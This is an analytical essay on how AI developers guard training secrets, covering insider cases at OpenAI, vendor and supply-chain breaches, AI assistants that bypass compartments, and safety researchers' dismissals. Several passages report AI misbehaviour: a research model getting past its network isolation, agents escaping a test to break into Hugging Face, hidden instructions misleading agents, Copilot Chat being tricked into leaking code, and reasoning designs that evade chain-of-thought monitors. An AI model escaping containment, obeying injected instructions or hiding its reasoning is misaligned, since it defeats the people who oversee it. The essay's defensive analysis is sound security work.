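Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations there, and the allegations against him are unproven. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026 behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized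 to enter the room or attend the meetings.

Prosecutors also say in the complaint that Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to this report, he repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI company, and sought internal context such as Slack messages.

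Prosecutors say security cameras recorded him entering the room on 5 October and checking behind the television, and staff found a second device in his bag that day. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

OpenAI said at the time that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). In November, prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations in September. Many involved "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Both statements could be true, because OpenAI's did not cover recorded conversations. A vendor that had lost a month of executive discussions could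 therefore truthfully tell the hospital that no insider had ever taken its weights or code.

If the allegations are right, a smaller group would not have helped much, because the meetings were already restricted and Alfozan was outside the group. A recorder captures everything said in a room however many people are present, although fewer meetings about a secret would give it less to capture. The missing safeguard seems to have been a physical barrier to enforce the rule about who could enter.

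Training the people in the meetings would not have revealed the device, but training other staff to question a colleague who hangs around a room without a reason might have. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery. Screeners had few warning signs to find, since he had studied at MIT and worked in Silicon Valley for years.

Monitoring was only partly successful. Staff found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3, and only about two days after someone had installed it, by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI says it then used AI to identify the employee. But if the recordings do date from throughout September, somebody had been recording for weeks. The employee's searches about meeting rooms and meetings might have raised an alarm earlier, though many employees look up the same things for ordinary reasons. Checking the room more often and fitting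 a door that only authorised staff could open would have been more reliable defences.

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, not for trade-secret theft or espionage. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and deny any covert ties to the Saudi government. A judge granted him $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to return him to custody, and a hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

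### xAI and the engineer who was leaving

In the third case, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had intended to join its rival OpenAI, over trade secrets. It also sued OpenAI, arguing that the company had wanted information about advanced training techniques and the development of Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets.

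Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed the revised suit for good in June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her rulings did not decide the separate case against Li.

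Lin also observed that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring, as Konduparty (2026) reports. That view is sensible, but it makes it harder for a company to protect its know-how. Candidates have to describe past achievements to get the job, and the most impressive one may be the technique their old employer most wants to keep secret. The old employer will find it hard to win a case against the new employer unless the new employer pushes for confidential details.

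Limiting access to a smaller group would help only if Li, a senior engineer, had not needed the information for his job. Monitoring might reveal a departing employee copying files, but not what they say in an interview at another company. Training looks most useful here. An exit briefing can tell departing employees which parts of their work they may describe, so that honest ones don't have to guess, though dishonest ones will ignore it.

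### Suspicion by nationality

The Justice Department's headline about Alfozan begins "Saudi National Arrested", and ABC News's headline about Ding begins "Chinese national arrested". A security manager who reads many such headlines may conclude that the simplest way to screen staff is to keep certain nationalities away from the secrets. Critics fear that vetting will become exclusion by nationality, whatever the written policy says.

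During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. According to The Wire China, it brought a series of mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups criticised, and the Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. Suppose a company has 500 employees from a country whose government it worries about, and one of them is a thief. Excluding all 500 would shut out 499 honest people. It would not stop thieves from other countries, and both Theodore Hall and Edward Snowden were Americans. Alfozan was reportedly the only Saudi employee at OpenAI, so a rule about Saudi employees there would have applied only to him.

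A restricted group makes this kind of discrimination easier to hide. A manager can leave someone off the list and say that their work doesn't require access, and hardly anyone outside the group knows enough to disagree. The company could guard against this by recording the reason for every refusal and periodically checking whether most of the people refused are of one nationality.

The main reply to the objection is that screening can be based on what people do and what they can access. The evidence that convicted Ding concerned his conduct, chiefly the copying, and Google could have acted on his undeclared jobs and borrowed badge whatever his nationality. The case against Alfozan likewise depends on a recorder, a room he had no authority to enter and a collection of audio files. A company can apply the same checks to everyone who has the same access, and stricter ones to people with more.

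Judge Chhabria upheld Ding's convictions for taking the files but rejected the claim that he had done it for China. Google's loss was about the same in either case.

I think the reply is right, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A rule requiring staff to report foreign travel and contact with foreign officials will affect an engineer with parents in Shanghai far more often than one with parents in Ohio, even though it applies to everyone. Contact with officials can also be ordinary. Prosecutors stress Alfozan's communications with the Saudi communications ministry, but officials from that ministry were visiting OpenAI's offices that September.

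Ignoring foreign ties would also be a mistake, because governments sometimes pressure people through relatives in their home countries. The employees most exposed to this pressure are victims first, even if it could make them a security risk. An engineer who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat against their parents will probably keep quiet, so a company that wants to hear about such threats has to make reporting them safe.

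## Ways around the boundary: shared tools, suppliers and AI assistants

A secret can reach people outside the access list even if everyone on the list is honest and careful. Suppose a developer keeps a training recipe in a separate repository that only thirty researchers can open. One of them explains the recipe in a video meeting, and a transcription service transcribes the conversation. Another pastes two settings from the recipe into a chat channel to answer a colleague's question. A backup system copies the channel overnight, and the company's AI assistant adds the meeting transcript to the documents it can search.

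The original file is still in the locked repository, and the access list still has thirty names. But much of the recipe is now also in the transcript, the chat, the backup and the assistant's index, each with its own users and administrators. If outside firms run any of these services, some of their staff may be able to read it too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list stray copies among the ways an attacker can bypass a company's access controls. Their examples include chat logs, email attachments, shared documents, draft conference papers, grant applications and abandoned code. If a vendor tells a hospital that only thirty people can see its training methods, it has probably counted the people with access to the original file and left out those who can see the copies.

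### What staff write and say on company systems

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. According to NDTV, OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If so, the hacker did not reach the model's weights or any locked code, but details of the company's most important model were in channels that every employee could read, with no access list to restrict them. Outsiders don't know how useful the details were.

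Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo that year about his fear that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the theft. When OpenAI restricted access to its o1 project in 2024, the rules covered conversations as well as files, which closed the kind of gap the hacker had used, at least for that project.

Anthropic had a similar gap in 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, took part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. Cathedral's staff tried for several days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October.

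Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that nobody had reached customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights. Press accounts of Cathedral's findings don't contradict that.

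The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Anthropic and Cathedral each have an interest in their own version of events. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells AI security services to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising, as Infobae points out in its account of the Washington Post's story. On 2 November, OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, announced that Cathedral would help test its own defences. The Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief at the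 AI company Cognition, to review the findings. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia. That is a sensible response, but monitoring that detects an intruder only after they have read a transcript can't keep its contents secret.

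Information about salaries and job offers can help someone steal development secrets, even though it is not one of those secrets itself. An attacker who wants to target the restricted group first has to find out who is in it. A personnel system may reveal which researchers a company values most and what it pays them, and so roughly what it would cost to hire them away.

Transcription tools also create records of conversations that used to leave none. Someone at OpenAI allegedly had to hide a recorder in a meeting room to get such a record, but these tools now make one every day with everyone's consent. A transcript could help security, because a company can keep a file inside a compartment and log who opens it, which it can't do with a spoken remark. But the company has to treat the transcript of a restricted meeting as a restricted document from the moment the software creates it.

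Infobae describes each AI laboratory as two companies, one that builds the model behind vault-like security and another that pays salaries, sells licences and chats on Slack, using the same tools as any other business. The description fits, and helps to explain why companies restrict weights more tightly than conversations, because few employees ever need to copy the weights but nearly all need to send messages. The recent intrusions don't show how strong the vault is, although Infobae concludes that they "bounced off" it. In none of the accounts did an intruder try to get the weights and fail. The intruders got into ordinary business systems, and the weights were kept elsewhere, which is a real protection.

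### Contractors and suppliers as members in effect

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company released it only to a limited number of organisations for testing. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they had apparently got in with the help of credentials that one member had from a job with a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and a person familiar with the group said they had not used the model for hacking.

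Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the problem from journalists.

If Anthropic's account is right, the model's weights were well protected, but weak control over who could use the model let the group use it without having a copy. Anthropic could close that access, whereas it would have permanently lost control of a stolen copy. Outsiders still learned what an unreleased model could do, and anyone with enough of a model's answers can train another model on them.

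The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to restricting access through vendor environments instead of technical controls. That contrast is a little too sharp, because a vendor's environment can have good technical controls. But another company chooses and runs them. When a developer approves an organisation, it may not know whether three people or three hundred there will have access, who hired them or what training they have had.

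AI companies, like most others, build their programs partly from free packages that volunteers and other firms publish. Unlike contractors, many of these publishers have no contract with the company using their code. In May 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into some of these packages, and it ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. The code stole credentials that gave access to a limited number of internal code repositories, according to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI replaced the credentials.

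The experts in the RAND study thought that even the weakest class of attacker could compromise software suppliers, but that tampering with hardware would be much harder for them. At ISL3, RAND calls for auditing outside software, staying on a fixed version so that a poisoned update isn't installed automatically, and copying other people's code only in a separate environment. ISL5 requires separate suppliers, so one compromised supplier can't give an attacker access to every compartment.

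Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". That holds for the systems a vendor can reach, so the harm from a supplier breach depends on what information people have put within the supplier's reach. A flaw in a sales program exposes a training recipe only if the program, or an account that someone can take over through it, can reach the recipe. Cathedral's agents came in through suppliers and reportedly found discussions of advanced models, but no source code.

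Companies deliberately give some outsiders access. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its safety work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can receive model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), source code, training data and technical documentation. For a thief's purposes, an assessor who reads a training recipe belongs to the restricted group, even if they aren't on the company's staff list.

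Such members need not be a greater risk than employees. OpenAI has limited what each organisation may see and which OpenAI employees its staff may freely talk to. They also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, a restriction that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained about in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Whatever its effect on their assessments, this restriction means that someone who stole a member's account could not use it to read years of staff conversations. In 2023 an intruder could read company-wide channels without belonging to any project.

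Technicians at the cloud companies that host a developer's models are also among these outsiders. A vendor could leave them all out and still truthfully tell the hospital that only a small group of the vendor's employees has access.

### One employee's connected tools

In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, reached OpenAI's shared code repository. They started with a weakness in OpenAI's public user forum and went on to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of these employees had connected the coding agent Codex to the company's code. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the researchers took less than 72 hours to get from the forum to the repository. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, then stopped without reading the source code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they reported the problem.

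They used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the work and spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The AI spending was well within the budget of RAND's second class of attacker, a lone professional, although the work took three skilled people. Capable AI agents have made some of this work faster since RAND's experts judged what each class could do, so a company that chose a defence against one class may now face weaker attackers who can do the same things.

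OpenAI says the weights were not in the shared repository. Because the researchers stopped, the incident didn't test whether the company's locked repositories would have kept them out. That would probably have depended on whose account they had taken. The researchers wrote that "the scope of what we could theoretically access was huge" because employees can connect Codex and ChatGPT to code, Slack and email. If the employee had belonged to a restricted group and had also connected the group's repository to these tools, the researchers would have had a member's access without stealing anything else.

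GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's repository, lets a company decide which repositories an account can read, but not which folders within one. A company can also require other engineers to review a change before it becomes part of the code. That could have kept Hacktron's proposal out of OpenAI's programs, but it would not have stopped anyone from reading the code. Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group, who advises companies on security, told Plumb that code with different levels of trust may need separate repositories.

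### An assistant that can read more than its user

At Hacktron's target, the agent had the same access as the employee who had connected it. Giving an assistant its own account can create a different problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant or research tool with access to all of a company's code becomes "an intermediary with broader permissions than any individual user" and may show compartmented material to someone who has no permission to see it.

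For example, suppose FrontierOrg, the invented company in the RAND study, has reached ISL3, with the training recipe in ALPINE and Dr. Chen's team in SUMMIT. It then introduces an AI assistant that answers questions about internal work. To make the answers useful, the engineers let the assistant's account read every team's files.

Dr. Chen asks the assistant which mix of data makes training most efficient. The assistant searches under its own account and finds the recipe on ALPINE's server. The server confirms that the assistant has permission to read the file and sends it. The assistant then writes Dr. Chen a summary that includes the settings.

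Every check worked as designed. The server allowed the request because it had no information showing that the question came from Dr. Chen. Its log records only that the assistant opened a file, which happens thousands of times a day. Dr. Chen may not realise that the answer came from a restricted document.

Without the assistant, an attacker with her account would have got a sanitised summary that ALPINE's owner had approved. Now the attacker can ask the assistant for the recipe in plain English, and then for every other team's secrets. FrontierOrg still has its codewords, agreements and transfer logs, but its protection against anyone who can use the assistant is back to about ISL1.

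Making the assistant search with the user's permissions fixes this. Each request carries Dr. Chen's identity, and the server checks whether she, rather than the assistant, may read the file. It refuses to send ALPINE's recipe, so the assistant answers from SUMMIT's files and the approved summary. The log now records who made each request, and a run of refused requests for other teams' files could reveal that someone has stolen her account.

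The check has to come before the assistant reads the file, because a model can't reveal a file it never received. If an engineer leaves the broad access in place and only instructs the model not to reveal ALPINE's secrets, the model still has the recipe during the conversation, and users are good at talking models out of their instructions.

The assistant may also save its answers and conversation histories. If it reuses an answer it wrote for an ALPINE engineer when Dr. Chen asks a similar question, it has passed on the secret without opening a file. Saved answers and conversation histories therefore need the same access lists as the documents they draw on.

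Checking permissions can't help if FrontierOrg has trained the assistant on ALPINE's code, because the recipe may then be in the assistant's weights, where no server can withhold it from only some users. The company would have to train a separate assistant for each compartment or leave restricted material out of the training data. RAND's framework calls for controls on using insights as training data starting at ISL2, and at ISL4 it bars coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

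An AI assistant that only opens files its user is allowed to see still makes it easier to piece together a secret from approved summaries. A researcher would need days to compare twenty summaries, while the assistant can do it in a minute. The engineer charged with bugging OpenAI's conference room allegedly used an internal AI tool to research the company's meetings. Much of what such a tool finds may also be available to any employee who searches thoroughly.

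Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about leaks between compartments, but they describe no case in which an internal assistant carried a secret from one compartment to another. Their closest example is from 2025, when researchers showed that outsiders could trick GitHub's Copilot Chat, a commercial product, into leaking code and passwords from private repositories. The FrontierOrg leak can happen without an attacker, through one careless choice of permissions, so companies could have had such leaks without noticing them.

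OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the models that its own staff use. Staff can give these models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's summary, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI relies on the models' training, system-level safeguards and live monitoring to stop them from getting round security limits or sending sensitive information to the wrong place. It is unclear from the summary whether a model searches with its own permissions or with those of the employee using it.

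### Counting the agents

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading developers. Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model produced (Fortune, 2026). Agents have to read training code to write it, so a restricted group of fifty researchers may give several hundred agents access to its secret, and the headcount that a vendor gives the hospital includes none of them.

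An AI agent with access to a secret poses different risks from a person. It has no debts or friends at a rival company, and nobody can hire it away. But a thief can steal its credentials, and an attacker may be able to mislead it by hiding instructions in a document it reads. To measure how widely a secret is shared, developers should count the credentials that open it, whether people or software use them.

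The table extends the earlier calculation, in which each person has a 0.1 percent chance of a compromise in a year. The numbers of people and agents are again invented.

| Who can open the recipe | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 researchers on the list | 4.9% |
| The same, plus 20 administrators | 6.8% |
| The same, plus 30 people at suppliers | 9.5% |
| The same, plus 200 agents with permanent credentials, each as risky as a person's | 26% |
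| The same 100 people, plus 200 agents whose credentials carry a twentieth of that risk | 10.4% |

The official list accounts for less than a fifth of the risk in the fourth row. The last row shows why the design of the credentials matters more than the number of agents. Avakian recommends giving each agent its own identity, a credential that soon expires and the narrowest permissions that will do the job. GitHub, for example, can give a program credentials that last an hour and open only selected repositories. An agent should have access only to files that the engineer using it may open and the task requires. If an ALPINE engineer asks an agent to repair the program that loads training data, the agent needs only that program. This just-in-time access is easier to apply to agents than to people, who lose patience with requesting the same permissions repeatedly.

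An agent that uses the engineer's own login makes that account more dangerous to lose, though it doesn't add a row to the table. If the extra exposure doubles each researcher's chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the original fifty is compromised rises from 4.9 to 9.5 percent.

A company's agents often run on the same model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on others. The table's 26 percent is therefore too high, because it counts two hundred agents with the same weakness as two hundred independent chances. But if several compartments use the same agents, they are also more likely to leak together. Dividing researchers into four groups protects a secret much less when all four use the same model.

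Agents can also break out of a boundary themselves. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 did not report a leak, but a company that keeps a recipe on an isolated network is relying on that isolation to hold. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which may be fast enough to prevent a leak of the weights but not of a recipe.

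Avakian advises security teams to start with the credential instead of the agent, by finding out which identity each agent uses, which repositories it can read or change, and which other systems it can reach. If nobody can answer quickly, he told Plumb, "that's probably the first problem to fix". An access review that covers only employees would miss this problem.

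## What restriction costs: slower research and fewer people able to object

An access list that keeps thieves away from a training recipe also excludes colleagues who might improve it or notice that it is dangerous. A company that counts only the leaks it prevents will overlook these drawbacks, some of which affect people outside the company.

### How much delay is worth accepting

Research slows when teams can't share their results, as OpenAI's staff complained when the company limited information about o1 to approved staff. A team may spend weeks on an idea without knowing that another team has already tried it and failed. A question that used to take one Slack message now needs a request, an approval and a summary with the secrets removed. According to *AI Integrity*, many security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which keep the industry from adopting them.

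Among 200 researchers, there are 19,900 pairs who could swap ideas. Dividing the researchers into four compartments of 50 leaves 4,900 such pairs, about a quarter. The real loss is smaller because people mostly talk to their own teams anyway. But the lost conversations are between people who know different things, and those can be the most useful.

Nobody seems to have measured the slowdown at an AI company, but we can roughly calculate how much delay would be worth accepting. Suppose the 200 researchers share a secret that gives their company a six-month lead, and a leak would wipe out the lead. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, dividing them into four groups lowers the expected loss from 18 percent of the secret's value to 4.9 percent. The difference is 13 percent of six months, or about 24 days. Compartments are then worth having only if they delay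 the company's progress by less than 24 days a year, a slowdown of six or seven percent.

If a determined state raises each person's chance of leaking to 2 percent, restricting access cuts the expected loss from 98 percent of the lead to 64 percent. That saves about 63 days, so the company could accept a 17 percent slowdown. Both figures overstate the benefit of compartments, because a thief still has to make the stolen method work and would rarely erase the whole lead. A company that mainly fears opportunists should probably stop at ordinary file permissions.

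Better design can reduce the delay, for instance by giving people just the parts of a project they need, as OpenAI later did. Some people would welcome slower research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Compartments are a poor way to do that, though, because they also slow the safety researchers who need to know how a model was made to find out why it misbehaves.

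### Who is left to notice a mistake

The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance that somebody spots a problem. If each person who can see a recipe has a 2 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in it, the chance that at least one of them notices is 98 percent with 200 people, 64 percent with 50, and 18 percent with ten.

The model overestimates the benefit of a large group. The few people who work on a recipe every day are much more likely to find a flaw than a colleague who could open the file but never does. People who trained in the same places also tend to miss the same flaws, so their chances of finding one are not independent.

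Employees who notice a problem also need the company to act on their warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the events from twenty Democratic members of Congress. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, OpenAI's employees saw the problem and reported it, but the company did not act.

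The usual remedy is to admit safety staff to every compartment, which adds little risk of leaks. Adding five safety specialists to a group of 50 raises the annual chance of a compromise from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. If each specialist has a 20 percent chance of noticing a given flaw, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the five will notice it. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must receive its complete risk reports serves a similar purpose.

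A specialist who finds a hazard needs to be able to tell someone who can act on it, but the compartment's rules may forbid discussing it outside. The rules can also be unclear, as they seem to have been at OpenAI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were safety researchers at OpenAI. All three had worked on the chain of thought, the scratchpad where reasoning models such as o1 write out their working before they answer. People or monitoring software can read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should keep this reasoning readable. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

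In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model architectures (designs for the network itself) that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. According to The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Mint, OpenAI's internal designs are one of its most closely guarded secrets. A design that hides a model's reasoning is therefore both a secret and a hazard, because it could put its owner ahead of rivals but would also weaken one of the main ways of catching the model misbehaving.

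Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

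Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he shared the worry about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over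 Signal Chats*.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, but did not say what it was. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

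The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. In an open letter, the three deny being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies leaking.

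OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and it never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported it immediately and told nobody else what it said. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

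If Wang's account is right, OpenAI failed at one of the simplest parts of access control. She had asked the company to remove the permission, and an access review should have caught it even if she hadn't. Unneeded access is a danger to employees as well as the company, because they can get into trouble over files they never wanted access to.

The public can't tell who is right about the rest, and both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule about approved channels without leaking anything, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI has a fair reason not to tell the public which details it thinks leaked, since that would confirm them. It had much less reason to withhold them from the three researchers, who presumably already knew them. If it never gave the researchers a specific written charge, that is the weakest part of its case.

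Formal compartments might have prevented some of the confusion. At ISL3, members of a compartment sign an agreement, which could have specified which subjects Korbak could discuss with METR's investigators and on which app. The researchers wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", which suggests they relied on custom. Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules for how staff deal with outside auditors.

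Korbak also says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has a personal stake in the matter, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff don't know what the three did and so can't tell how to avoid doing the same. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

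The members of Congress wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

### What outside reviewers can see

The dismissals also threatened another safeguard, outside review. Reviewers might find and report a hazard that a company's own staff can't discuss publicly, but they need access to sensitive information to do so. In 2026, reviewers and companies argued about how much access to give.

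Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI had already run a three-week pilot with METR and Redwood, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November it named four organisations, including Apollo Research, for a larger programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo published.

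| Arrangement | Reviewers | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | Six METR employees | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk teams; no model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly |
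| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher from each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | A 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public; OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not disclose the redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo, from November 2026 | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff; no internal Slack | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

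The rule about disclosing redactions matters because readers know to trust a conclusion a little less if a reviewer can tell them that the company removed some evidence. Readers of the pilot's public summary had no such warning, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from a junior employee's misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

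Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Korbak called the November terms a quiet retreat from that promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of review and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to talk to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. The programme still doesn't match the promise, because a new employee would have Slack and could question colleagues informally.

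Anthropic's agreement is the more open of the two, but it involves few people. Jacob Krell, the security consultant who commented on the Cathedral intrusion, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That is a good reason not to be reassured when they report nothing on a subject, but a weaker reason to doubt what they do find. METR has already found something significant at Anthropic.

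METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with AI speeding up the company's own research, with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated how much research was accelerating, which nobody limited to the public version could have established.

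Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so readers had to rely on METR's account for much of it. According to METR, much of this evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers lose little by relying on a trusted reviewer's summary when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous they lose the chance to interpret it differently.

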